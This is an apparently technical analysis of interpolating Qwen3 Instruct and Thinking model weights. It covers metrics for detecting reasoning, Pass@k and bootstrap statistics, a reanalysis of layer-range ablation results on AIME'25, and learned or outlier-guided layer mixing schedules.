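One alternative is to count words and phrases that signal checking or backtracking, such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "let me verify". In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted these for three Qwen3 models that can answer with or without thinking. On competition problems, the models averaged 1 to 2 such expressions per response with thinking off and about 120 to 130 with it on.

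Longer responses have room for more reasoning markers, so the density of markers is also useful. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) divides the number of markers by the number of tokens. Zhu and colleagues' figures for the 8B model give a density of about 0.5 markers per thousand tokens with thinking off and roughly 7 with it on.

A separate count is needed for the host, since a model with thinking turned off may still use some of these words. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found 646 occurrences of "wait" in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking responses to the 2024 AIME. High counts do not guarantee good reasoning. When Liu and Honavar pushed a model's residual stream toward its thinking state, the model produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many markers per point of accuracy gained as models that had improved through training.

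A measure based on probabilities avoids choosing a word list. Zhu and colleagues compared how likely the original model found each response with thinking on and with thinking off. For separate siblings, the natural adaptation is

s(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ_t [log p_Thinking(y_t) − log p_Instruct(y_t)]

where y_t is the *t*-th token of the response, |y| is the number of tokens, and each probability takes into account the prompt and all earlier tokens. A high score means that the response reads more like the Thinking model's writing than the Instruct model's. The experimenter should remove the tags first, or they will influence this measure too.

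Zhu and colleagues turned the scores into a win rate, the chance that a response scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the original model with thinking off. After they trained the 8B model with thinking off, its win rate was 94%, but its responses contained only 13 reflection words on average, compared with about 120 in true thinking mode. The win rate can therefore be near its maximum when the amount of reflection is still modest, so it is better for detecting a change than for measuring its size.

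A blind classifier can judge the text more directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, has a rubric that separates exposed deliberation from a polished explanation. First-person self-talk, self-correction and wavering count as deliberation, but a tidy solution under headings such as "Step 1" does not. This distinction matters because an Instruct host often solves problems step by step. The classifier, whether a person or a model, should see responses in random order, with the tags removed and the layer range hidden. Including responses from the pure Instruct and Thinking models would show whether the classifier can tell them apart.

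The number of tokens before the final answer is also informative, but how informative depends on the task. On AIME'25, the Instruct model's responses are already about two thirds as long as the Thinking model's. On GPQA-Diamond, the Instruct model averages 570 tokens in Wu and colleagues' results and the Thinking model averages 9,114, about 16 times as many, so a change in length there is better evidence of whether the hybrid has started to deliberate.

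### Mean@k, Pass@k and Vote@k

Mean@k and Pass@k extend Mean@64 and Pass@64 to any number k of answers per problem. Vote@k measures whether the most frequent of the k answers is right.

For Pass@k, Wu and colleagues use an estimator from 2021 work by Chen and colleagues on models that write code. If *c* of the *n* answers to a problem are right, then

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked from the n without repeats, are all wrong. The final score is the average over all problems.

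Suppose that two hybrids each give eight answers to three problems.

| Hybrid | Right answers on problems 1, 2 and 3 | Mean@8 | Pass@2 | Pass@8 | Vote@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 0 | 33.3% | 47.6% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| B | 8, 6, 0 | 58.3% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

On problem 2, hybrid A has two right answers, so its Pass@2 is 1 − C(6, 2)/C(8, 2) = 1 − 15/28, or 46.4%. The simpler formula 1 − (6/8)² gives 43.8% and underestimates Pass@2 on average. The table assumes that three of A's six wrong answers are the same number, so they outvote the two right ones.

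Hybrid B's Mean@8 is 25 points higher than A's, but its Pass@8 is the same. It solves problem 2 more reliably but still cannot solve problem 3. The whole-model sweep showed the same pattern on AIME'25 between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6.

If a layer range raises only Mean@k, it has probably made the host more reliable at problems the host could already solve occasionally. A rise in Pass@k at a large k suggests that the hybrid can solve new problems, but when Pass@64 is calculated from exactly 64 answers, one lucky answer to a previously unsolved problem adds 3.3 points on a set of 30 problems. Pass@8 calculated from the same 64 answers is steadier, because that one success adds only an eighth as much.

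Pass@k is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses among four options have a 90% chance of including the right answer at least once. Wu and colleagues therefore report Vote@8 instead on GPQA-Diamond.

All three measures also depend on how the grader finds the answer. Zhu and colleagues grade the last boxed expression and mark a response without one as wrong. A hybrid that solves a problem but garbles the ending therefore gets no credit, so the results should include a separate column for the share of responses without a readable answer.

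### Useful length, loops and truncated answers

A response may be long because the model is working through a hard problem, repeating the same paragraph, or hitting the token limit before it reaches an answer, and average length combines these cases. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that on hard problems, the model Nemotron-4B produced either responses under 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or responses of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy. If half the responses had 1,500 tokens and half had 20,000, the average would be 10,750, which is typical of neither group.

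Loops can account for much of the total length. *SEER* (2025) reports that 55.1% of an unmodified model's responses to a set of programming problems contained loops and 56.5% hit the length limit. Loops caused most of the truncations.

Hybrids may be particularly prone to looping. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones looped often, even when the larger models rarely did. They see errors in what a model learned as a key cause. They did not test merged models, but mixing the weights of a few layers could also introduce errors. They found more looping at low temperature, where a model favors its most probable tokens, which is another reason to use the same sampling settings throughout.

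Loops also distort the measures of thinking. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that a surge of reflective sentences typically comes just before a loop, and if the loop itself contains a word like "wait", each repetition raises the reflection count. A program can flag responses in which a long passage repeats several times, and the experimenter can then count reflection words only up to the first repeat.

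The token limit affects accuracy as well as length. In one of Liu and Honavar's experiments, accuracy fell by 4 points at the strongest setting, although the density of reasoning markers kept rising. Liu and Honavar attribute the fall to truncation, because more responses were reaching the limit. They also checked a separate result using only responses that ended normally, and it still held.

A useful report on each range would include the truncation rate, the loop rate and the median length. Without them, readers can't tell whether an average like the 32,151 tokens for range [0, 11] means that most answers were longer or that a minority ran to the limit.

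Length on correct answers alone is also worth reporting, because it excludes most of the runaway responses. But it can make a hybrid that solves harder problems look wordier than it is. If one hybrid solves only an easy problem in 5,000 tokens, and another solves the same problem in 5,000 tokens and a harder one in 25,000, their averages are 5,000 and 15,000, even though they used the same number of tokens on the problem they both solved. Comparing lengths only on problems that both solve, with equal weight for each problem, avoids this bias.

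### How much noise 30 problems leave

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between the noise caused by sampling different answers to a question and the noise caused by testing only some of the possible questions. The two sources of noise give very different margins of error for AIME'25.

If the 30 problems are the only ones of interest, only the sampled answers vary. Let p_i be the model's true accuracy on problem *i*. The standard error of Mean@64, the typical distance between the measured and true averages, is

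SE = √( Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / 64 ) / 30

The standard error is largest when every p_i is 0.5, at 0.5/√1,920, or about 1.1 percentage points. For the difference between two hybrids, the maximum is √2 times as large, or about 1.6 points. A gap of 5 points on these 30 problems is therefore very unlikely to be due to sampling alone.

If the 30 problems are treated as a sample of competition problems in general, the choice of problems adds much more uncertainty. The standard error can then reach 0.5/√30, or about 9 points, when the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Reducing the error in that case requires more problems, because generating more answers to the same 30 would only repeat the same results.

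Comparing two hybrids problem by problem can remove much of this uncertainty. Suppose that there are five problems, with these accuracies.

| Problem | Hybrid A | Hybrid B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 3 | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 4 | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 59% | 9 |

If the two columns came from unrelated sets of problems, the standard error of the 9-point difference would be about 24 points, mostly because the problems vary widely in difficulty. Difficulty affects both hybrids alike, so the per-problem differences vary much less, and their average has a standard error of about 3 points.

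A paired bootstrap makes this comparison without assuming the differences follow a bell curve. The program draws five problems at random from the five, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. If it draws problems 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, for example, the average is (5 + 5 + 15 + 15 + 0)/5 = 8. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the averages is an approximate 95% confidence interval. For AIME'25 it would draw 30 problems each time. Five problems are far too few for a trustworthy interval, and even 30 give only a rough one.

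The same procedure works for the think ratio and for length. It keeps all the answers to a problem together because 64 answers to one problem are not 64 independent tests of a hybrid. Pairing helps only to the extent that the same problems are hard for both hybrids. It also requires separate results for each problem, but Wu and colleagues' table of layer ranges gives only averages.

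## Reading the Qwen3-4B results, range by range

Wu and colleagues divided the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B into thirds for their layer ablation and mixed the Thinking model into five partial ranges of an Instruct host, each at λ = 0.8. They tested each hybrid on AIME'25 with 64 answers per problem, or 1,920 responses per setting. The table gives all their results, with the two pure models and the full mixture for comparison.

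| Layers mixed | Mean@64 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@64 | Vote@64 | Average tokens | Think ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 46.57 | 68.44 | 74.09 | 76.67 | 63.33 | 15,097 | 0.00 |
| [0, 11] | 42.50 | 71.25 | 77.96 | 80.00 | 50.00 | 32,151 | 0.00 |
| [12, 23] | 54.69 | 78.05 | 85.53 | 86.67 | 63.33 | 20,679 | 10.57 |
| [24, 35] | 51.35 | 72.92 | 78.10 | 80.00 | 63.33 | 14,987 | 31.20 |
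| [0, 23] | 59.06 | 83.17 | 89.60 | 93.33 | 70.00 | 18,044 | 48.13 |
| [12, 35] | 69.48 | 85.61 | 89.17 | 90.00 | 76.67 | 13,159 | 100.00 |
| [0, 35] (full mixture) | 80.47 | 90.33 | 91.67 | 93.33 | 83.33 | 17,574 | 99.95 |
| Pure Thinking model | 80.42 | 89.43 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 83.33 | 22,813 | 99.95 |

Each problem counts for 3.33 points on Pass@64 and Vote@64. The zero think ratio in the first row is expected, since Qwen documents this Instruct model as supporting only a non-thinking mode.

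### The case for the last two-thirds

Wu and colleagues conclude that the last two-thirds of the layers are vital for the thinking pattern. The best evidence for this is the range [12, 35], which leaves layers 0 to 11 at Instruct. All 1,920 responses still contain the closing tag. Average accuracy rises by 22.9 points, about two thirds of the full mixture's gain, and the responses are 25% shorter than the full mixture's.

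The range [0, 23] is a good comparison because it also has 24 layers at λ = 0.8, an average mixing weight of 0.53, and a single border between mixed and Instruct layers. Yet fewer than half of its responses contain the tag, its accuracy is 10.4 points lower, and it uses 37% more tokens. The number of mixed layers can't explain these differences. The size of the weight change might explain some of them, since the two models differ most in the middle-to-deep layers, but size alone seems unlikely to explain why mixing only the first third of the layers produces no tags at all.

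So the range [12, 35] is sufficient to produce the closing tag in this host. "Vital" also suggests that both thirds in that range are necessary, but the evidence for this is weaker. The range [0, 23] leaves out the last third and still produces the tag in 48.13% of responses, so the last third seems necessary for producing the tag reliably, but not for producing it at all. We don't know whether the middle third is necessary, because the results don't include a test of the first and last thirds together.

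### Where the text and the table disagree

Interpolating only the middle third of the layers puts the tag in 10.57% of responses (about 203), and interpolating only the last third puts it in 31.20% (about 599). Interpolating only the first third produces no tags. The middle and last thirds also raise accuracy above the Instruct model's, by 8.1 and 4.8 points respectively. These results come from the table in Wu and colleagues' paper, but they contradict the text of the January 2026 version, where Wu and colleagues write that interpolating any single third "fails to induce any thinking behavior" and performs poorly.

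They may have meant that no single third of the layers makes the hybrid think reliably, which is true. They may also have discounted the tags from the last third, which appear in almost a third of responses but don't make the average response longer.

The middle third has the opposite pattern, with the tag in only a tenth of responses but an average length 5,582 tokens above the Instruct model's. If the tagged responses accounted for all of that extra length, they would have to average about 68,000 tokens, three times the Thinking model's average. Most of the extra length must therefore come from untagged responses, and since accuracy also rises, some of it is probably useful reasoning.

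When both the middle and last thirds of the layers are mixed, responses average 13,159 tokens, which is shorter than with either third alone, and accuracy is far higher than with either. This result is not explained by the idea that the middle layers do the reasoning and the last layers write the tag, although that idea would fit with the last layers' direct influence on token scores.

### The first third can hurt or help

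The effects, interactions and rankings from here on are new calculations from the averages published by Wu and colleagues, who do not analyze the table's seven combinations of thirds as a set.

The first third of the layers shows why this is worth doing. The next table gives the effect of adding that third to each of the four possible starting points.

| Already mixed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens | Change in think ratio |
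|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.57 | 42.50 | −4.1 | +17,054 | 0 |
| Middle third | 54.69 | 59.06 | +4.4 | −2,635 | +37.6 |
| Last third | 51.35 | not run | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Middle and last thirds | 69.48 | 80.47 | +11.0 | +4,415 | −0.05 |

Testing the first third of the layers only on its own would be misleading, because its effect depends on which other layers are interpolated. Interpolating it alone more than doubles response length and lowers accuracy. Adding it to the middle third raises accuracy and shortens responses, and adding it to both other thirds raises accuracy by 11 points.

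It is unclear what goes wrong when only this range is mixed. Pass@64 goes up by one problem, but the most frequent answer is right on only 15 problems, down from 19. The hybrid seems to reach the right answer on slightly more problems but much less consistently. A minority of responses that don't stop until they hit a token limit could explain the length. If 26% of responses ran to a limit of 80,000 tokens and the rest stayed at the Instruct model's average, the overall average would be the 32,151 tokens in the table.

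The 4.1-point loss in accuracy may partly reflect the Instruct baseline's different sampling settings. That effect is probably small, because when Wu and colleagues tried twelve combinations of sampling settings on the uniform mixture at λ = 0.4, its average accuracy on IFEval varied by only 1.6 points, though they didn't repeat the check on AIME'25. If the full mixture was the only one that included the weights outside the layers, those weights may account for part of the 11.0-point gain.

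### The middle and last thirds work together

On their own, the middle third adds 8.1 points of accuracy and the last third adds 4.8. If the two effects were independent, mixing both would add 12.9 points. It adds 22.9. The difference is the interaction:

69.48 − 54.69 − 51.35 + 46.57 = 10.0 points

This is more than four times the largest standard error that sampling could produce on these 30 problems. The effect also appears in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which count a gain from 85% to 95% as larger than one from 50% to 60%, while percentage points count them the same. In log-odds, the middle third adds 0.33 and the last third adds 0.19, a sum of 0.52, but the two together add 0.96.

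The first and middle thirds also interact. Their separate effects, −4.1 and 8.1 points, sum to 4.1 before rounding, but their combined effect is 12.5, so the interaction is 8.4 points.

The interaction between the middle and last thirds gets smaller as the model gets more attempts at each problem.

| Measure | Middle third alone | Last third alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean@64 | +8.1 | +4.8 | +22.9 | 10.0 |
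| Pass@8 | +9.6 | +4.5 | +17.2 | 3.1 |
| Pass@32 | +11.4 | +4.0 | +15.1 | −0.4 |
| Pass@64 | +10.0 | +3.3 | +13.3 | 0.0 |

With 64 attempts, the Instruct model solves 23 problems at least once. Mixing the middle third of the layers raises that by three, mixing the last third by one, and mixing both by four. The combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains, so the extra benefit of mixing both is reliability. The hybrid gets the right answer much more often on problems that it could already solve occasionally with only one of the two thirds mixed.

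There is some risk of reading too much into this. The pure Thinking model solves 27 problems, as many as the hybrid with both thirds, so there was little room for an interaction to appear on Pass@64. There was somewhat more room on Pass@8, and the interaction there is already less than a third as large as on Mean@64.

The tags also show an interaction. The separate think ratios of 10.57% and 31.20% add up to about 42%, while the joint ratio is 100%. The exact size of this interaction means little, because the think ratio can't exceed 100% and jumps abruptly even when λ rises evenly in all layers.

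### Which third matters most?

How much a third contributes depends on which other thirds are already mixed, so no single number describes it. The middle third adds 8.1 points to the Instruct model, 16.6 if the first third is already mixed, and 18.1 if the last third is. The Shapley value is a standard way to average such numbers. It comes from game theory, where it was devised to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition.

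Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, gives the formula for *n* players as

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include player *i*, |S| is the number of players in the group, and v(S) is what the group produces. The factorial fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S come before *i* when all players line up in random order. For the layer ablation, the players are the three thirds of the layers, and v is the accuracy gained over the Instruct model.

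The three thirds can be added in only six orders, so it is simpler to list them all. Let *x* be the accuracy of the missing combination, with the first and last thirds mixed and the middle third at Instruct. Each row below adds the thirds in a different order and gives the change in accuracy from each addition.

| Order | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, middle, last | −4.1 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
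| First, last, middle | −4.1 | 80.5 − x | x − 42.5 |
| Middle, first, last | 4.4 | 8.1 | 21.4 |
| Middle, last, first | 11.0 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| Last, first, middle | x − 51.4 | 80.5 − x | 4.8 |
| Last, middle, first | 11.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | x/6 − 5.5 | 35.3 − x/3 | x/6 + 4.1 |

The last third is always 9.6 points ahead of the first third, because *x* enters both averages in the same way. The middle third's value falls as *x* rises, because a high *x* would mean that the host can do well without the middle third. The last third's value rises with *x*. The two are equal at x = 62.4, with the middle third ranking first below that point and the last third ranking first above it.

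Comparing the middle and last thirds directly gives the same threshold more quickly. Mixing only the middle third gives 54.69% accuracy, 3.34 points more than mixing only the last third (51.35%). For the two to tie overall, the last third must do better by the same margin when the first third is mixed too. The first and middle thirds together reach 59.06%, so the first and last thirds together would have to reach 59.06 + 3.34 = 62.40%. Neither the Instruct row nor the full-mixture row affects the ranking, so the doubts about sampling settings and outer weights don't apply to it. Sampling noise in the three averages used here still makes the threshold uncertain by a few points.

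The next table shows the three values for some possible results.

| Accuracy x of the missing combination | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.3, if the first and last thirds do not interact | 2.4 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| 55.7, if the first third adds as much to the last third as it does to the middle third | 3.8 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
| 62.4, the threshold | 4.9 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 70.0 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |

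The middle third seems the more likely answer, but this is uncertain. For *x* to reach the threshold of 62.4, the first and last thirds would need an interaction of about 15 points, and the two interactions that can be calculated from the published results are 8.4 and 10.0. However, the first third adds 11.0 points when both other thirds are mixed. If it added as much to the last third alone, *x* would be 62.3, almost at the threshold. One more run would settle the question unless the result were very close to 62.4.

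For the think ratio, the same calculation gives a threshold of 27.5%. The last third alone produces the tag in 31.20% of responses, so it ranks first unless adding the first third makes the tag less common. In the other comparisons, adding the first third either raised the think ratio or left it almost unchanged. The last third may well matter most for the tag, and the middle third for accuracy.

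### What the results support

The hybrid can write the closing tag every time (a think ratio of 100%) without any of the Thinking model's weights in layers 0 to 11. Those weights still matter for accuracy, and adding them to the middle third raises the think ratio from 10.57% to 48.13%.

Wu and colleagues go further and write that the complex reasoning patterns are predominantly stored in the middle and later layers. The table supports this if "predominantly" means that these layers produce most of the accuracy gain when they are mixed without the first third. It is less clear that anything is stored in a particular third, because mixing the first third can lower accuracy by four points or raise it by eleven, depending on what else is mixed. The choice of layers also deserves little credit unless an uneven mixture does better than a uniform one with the same average mixing weight.

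### What Wu and colleagues did not run

Apart from the missing combination, the most informative addition would be a test with the Thinking model as host. The published ranges already show what happens when layers of the full mixture are restored to Instruct. Restoring the first third lowers the score by 11.0 points and leaves the tag in place, while restoring the last third lowers it by 21.4 points and removes about half of the tags. But the full mixture is one-fifth Instruct in every layer, so it may stop thinking more easily than the pure Thinking model would.

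All the layer results also come from AIME'25. GPQA-Diamond would be a useful second benchmark because a change in length is a clearer sign of deliberation there.

Wu and colleagues varied λ in the larger Qwen pair and the Llama pair only by interpolating all layers together. Repeating the layer-range experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B would probably require a higher λ, because the tag appears later in that pair's sweep.

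A smaller pair of models provides some indirect evidence. *QA-Merging* (2026) compares the hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as they process the same problems. The differences are largest in several middle-to-late layers, in line with the Qwen3-4B results. The contrast is modest, though. The eight most divergent layers have an average cosine distance of 0.046, compared with 0.035 for the rest. Also, a large difference at layer 20 may have started in much earlier layers.

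The boundary at layer 24 is arbitrary and could cause some of the interaction. If it splits a block of layers that long reasoning depends on, interpolating the middle and last thirds would have a large effect together but little effect separately, which is roughly what the table shows. A sliding window of twelve layers would find such a block unless the block was wider than the window.

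## Accuracy against length: layer ranges, milder mixing and layer schedules

Most people who merge an Instruct model with a Thinking model want accurate answers in fewer tokens. A simple alternative to mixing a chosen range of layers is to mix every layer more weakly, which does not require knowing which layers matter. If this works just as well, mixing a chosen range can still help researchers study the role of depth, but it is not a better way to build a model.

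### A chosen range against a weaker mix everywhere

At λ = 0.8, mixing a 24-layer range of Qwen3-4B gives an average mixing weight of 0.53 across all layers, and mixing a single third gives 0.27. Wu and colleagues did not run uniform mixtures at exactly these values, but straight lines between neighboring points in their AIME'25 sweep give rough estimates of the accuracy. For example, accuracy is 62.5% at λ = 0.5 and 71.0% at λ = 0.6, and 0.53 is a third of the way between them, so the estimate is 65.3%.

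| Layers mixed at λ = 0.8 | Average mixing weight | Accuracy (%) | Uniform estimate (%) | Tokens | Uniform estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 11] | 0.27 | 42.5 | 53.4 | 32,151 | 15,300 |
| [12, 23] | 0.27 | 54.7 | 53.4 | 20,679 | 15,300 |
| [24, 35] | 0.27 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 14,987 | 15,300 |
| [0, 23] | 0.53 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 18,044 | 11,700 |
| [12, 35] | 0.53 | 69.5 | 65.3 | 13,159 | 11,700 |

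The position of the layer range matters even when the average is the same: [12, 35] scores about 4 points above the uniform estimate, while [0, 23] scores about 6 points below it and uses 54% more tokens. The estimates for 0.53 are uncertain, though, because results change suddenly around that value. A uniform mixture there could plausibly score from 62.5% to 71.0%.

Someone who just wants a good model can ignore the estimates and use the uniform mixture at λ = 0.6. It scores 71.0% with 12,681 tokens, while the best layer range, [12, 35], scores 69.5% with 13,159. The accuracy gap is small enough to be sampling noise. The uniform mixture scores about 12 points or more above each of the other four ranges and uses fewer tokens than any of them.

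Single thirds do not do well either. The middle third scores about a point above its uniform estimate but uses 35% more tokens. The last third scores about two points below its estimate at nearly the same length, and the first third is far worse on both measures. A uniform mixture at λ = 0.4 scores 55.8% with 12,448 tokens, which is more accurate and shorter than any of the thirds. Even at λ = 0.2, which is below the thirds' average, uniform mixing is slightly more accurate than the last third, scoring 52.2% with 16,794 tokens.

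Concentrated mixing has a distinctive effect only on the closing tag. Mixing just the last third of the layers produces the tag in almost a third of responses, compared with 1.4% for uniform mixing at λ = 0.4. A strong mix in a few layers can therefore trigger the Thinking model's layout at an average weight where a weak mix in every layer rarely does. In these results, that doesn't make the model more accurate for its length.

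### Equal averages and equal distances

The average mixing weight is only one way to match a range with a uniform mixture. Another is to match how far the weights move from the Instruct model, the control described earlier. If the siblings differ by the same amount *c* in every layer, the formula for *n* mixed layers reduces to

d = λ · c · √n

A uniform mixture moves as far as 24 layers at 0.8 when λ = 0.8 · √(24/36) = 0.65, and as far as 12 layers at 0.8 when λ = 0.46. These values are higher than the averages over all 36 layers, 0.53 and 0.27, because distance is calculated from squared changes, so one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same sum.

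By the same straight-line estimate, a uniform mixture at 0.65 would score about 73.5% with 14,000 tokens. At this equal distance, [12, 35] scores 4 points lower than the uniform mixture, whereas at equal average λ it scored higher by about the same margin. The siblings differ most in the middle-to-deep layers, so [12, 35] moves the weights further than the formula implies, and the matching uniform λ would be above 0.65. A uniform mixture at 0.46 would score about 60%, more than any of the three single thirds.

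Neither match is obviously the right one, so these results do not establish that [12, 35] beats uniform mixing.

Two more runs would allow range and uniform mixing to be compared at equal averages without estimates. Mixing [12, 35] at λ = 0.75 gives an average of exactly 0.5, and λ = 0.9 gives exactly 0.6, so both could be compared directly with published results. The runs would also show how the range behaves at other strengths, since Wu and colleagues tested it only at 0.8. At about 13,000 tokens per response, each run would take around 25 million tokens. The tied matrix and final normalization should be treated the same way in the range and uniform mixtures, because mixing them only in the uniform ones could favor uniform mixing.

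### Typhoon R1, a schedule chosen by hand

A layer range is a schedule with only two levels, λ inside the range and 0 outside it. Pipatanakul and colleagues used a smoother schedule to build Typhoon R1, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model for Thai. They wanted the reasoning of DeepSeek's model without its tendency to switch out of Thai. They assumed that early and middle layers handle comprehension and abstract thinking, while later layers handle fluent output.

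Their first merge kept DeepSeek's share at 75% in every layer. The tapered merge, which lowers the share to 12.5% between layer 53 and the last layer, raised the proportion of responses that stayed in the question's language from 59.8% to 87.6%.

Reasoning accuracy fell slightly, from 64.9% to 62.2% averaged over mathematics and programming in English and Thai. On AIME problems, accuracy stayed at 46.6% in English but fell from 50% to 40% in Thai, a difference of three problems out of 30.

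After the taper, DeepSeek's share still averages about 44% over the tapered layers and about 64% over all layers. In another merge, Pipatanakul and colleagues used only 25% DeepSeek in every layer, and 96.6% of responses contained thinking. The fine-tuned Thai model also wrote thinking sections almost every time without any merging, so the 100% think accuracy after the taper is weak evidence about whether late layers matter for starting to think.

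The improvement in Thai is more interesting, and it fits the finding by Lasbordes and colleagues that a window of English layers had to end well before the top of the network for reasoning to stay in French. However, a uniform merge at 64% might also have improved the Thai, because it contains less of the DeepSeek model. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing the DeepSeek share in particular layers.

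### GRIP, a schedule learned from rewards

GRIP, a method from So and colleagues, learns the schedule through reinforcement learning. It mixes the Qwen3-4B siblings using 74 weights. Each layer has one weight for attention and one for the feed-forward network, and the final normalization and the tied matrix have one each. All 74 start at 0.8. Both source models stay frozen, so training changes only these weights.

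For each training problem, the current mixture writes 16 responses. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns

r = 1 − 0.4 · g

where *g* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how long the response is compared with the other correct responses to that problem. A correct response of average length earns 0.8. One that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89. Training also capped responses at 10,240 tokens, about half of what the Thinking model averages on AIME'25, so a model that reasoned too long would often earn nothing because it never reached an answer.

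The update to each mixing weight depends on how the training loss would respond if that module moved along the straight line between the two siblings. With λ_k = 1/(1 + e^(−ρ_k)) for module *k*, the quantity that training adjusts is ρ_k, and its gradient is

∂Loss/∂ρ_k = ⟨∂Loss/∂θ_k, θ_Thinking,k − θ_Instruct,k⟩ · λ_k(1 − λ_k)

The angle brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up. If moving the module toward either sibling doesn't affect the reward, this sum is close to zero and the mixing weight barely changes.

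So and colleagues tested the result on AIME'25, two easier mathematics sets, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 76.0 | 10,856 |
| Uniform mixture, λ = 0.8 | 75.7 | 9,189 |
| GRIP | 76.5 | 7,930 |
| One learned weight per layer | 73.5 | 7,571 |
| Evolutionary search over the same 74 weights | 70.1 | 8,413 |
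| Instruct | 58.3 | 3,153 |

GRIP uses 27% fewer tokens than the Thinking model at about the same accuracy, and 14% fewer than the uniform mixture at 0.8. But much of its advantage over uniform mixing comes from AIME'25, where it solves two more of the 30 problems and uses 26% fewer tokens. Across the other four benchmarks, GRIP is 0.6 points less accurate than the uniform mixture and uses 7% fewer tokens.

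The AIME'25 result is also noisy. Every score on that benchmark corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests that each model answered each problem once. If so, each score's standard error from sampling could be as high as 9 percentage points. The evaluation also stopped responses at 32,768 tokens, which penalizes the models that reason longest. The Thinking model scored 73.3% under this limit, compared with 80.4% in Wu and colleagues' tests, though the sampling settings also differed.

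GRIP's main comparison is with a uniform mixture whose average weight differs from its own. GRIP's learned weights average about 0.67, based on the approximate values that So and colleagues report and counting attention and feed-forward networks equally. A uniform mixture at 0.67 would therefore be the most informative comparison. On AIME'25, lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.6 in Wu and colleagues' uniform mixture shortened outputs by 28% but also reduced accuracy by 9.5 points, so milder mixing alone probably would not reproduce GRIP's result there, if that result holds up with more samples. In a separate sweep of uniform mixtures by So and colleagues, the best average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 76.0%, only half a point below GRIP's.

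The version with one learned weight per layer is the closest match to a plain layer schedule. It is 2.2 points less accurate than the uniform mixture at 0.8, but its outputs are 18% shorter, so it offers a different trade-off and not a clear improvement. When So and colleagues tested it, it had trained for 230 steps, compared with 750 for the full version. The full version's weights did most of their moving in the first 300 steps, so the simpler schedule may not have finished training. The comparison therefore cannot show how much GRIP gains from separating attention from feed-forward networks.

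The weights that GRIP learned vary with depth. So and colleagues grouped the layers into three bands.

| Layers | Attention, share of Thinking | Feed-forward, share of Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.85–0.9 | about 0.75 |
| 9 to 26 | about 0.7 | about 0.55 |
| 27 to 35 | about 0.6 | about 0.65 |

The early layers stay near the starting value. The middle feed-forward networks move furthest toward Instruct, dropping to about 0.3 during training before partly recovering. Individual layers differ widely, which the band averages don't show. By the end, the standard deviation between layers is around 0.30 for both attention and feed-forward networks, so a typical layer is far from the average, and two neighboring layers in the same band may have very different values.

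### ORCA, a schedule from unusually large activations

Training a schedule takes time, so several groups have tried to calculate one from the models instead. *Outlier Matters* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its schedule on outliers, which are values inside the network more than five times the average. The researchers counted the outliers in each of the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found more near the beginning and end of the network than in the middle. Their method, ORCA, uses a larger share of the reasoning model in layers with more outliers.

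The formula first rescales each layer's outlier share D_i:

D̃_i = 2α · (D_i − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)

It then sets the mixing weight to

λ_i = λ + D̃_i − (average of D̃ over all layers)

with α = 0.1. Suppose that three layers have outlier shares of 1%, 3% and 5%, and λ is 0.7. The rescaled values are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, their average is 0.1, and the mixing weights become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Because the formula subtracts the average, the mean mixing weight is always λ. ORCA's layer schedule therefore has exactly the same average as the uniform merge it modifies.

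Zhu and colleagues compared this schedule with four alternatives, using average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Schedule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 53.6 |
| Rising with depth | 45.6 |
| Falling with depth | 47.2 |
| Random | 52.7 |
| Guided by outliers | 54.9 |

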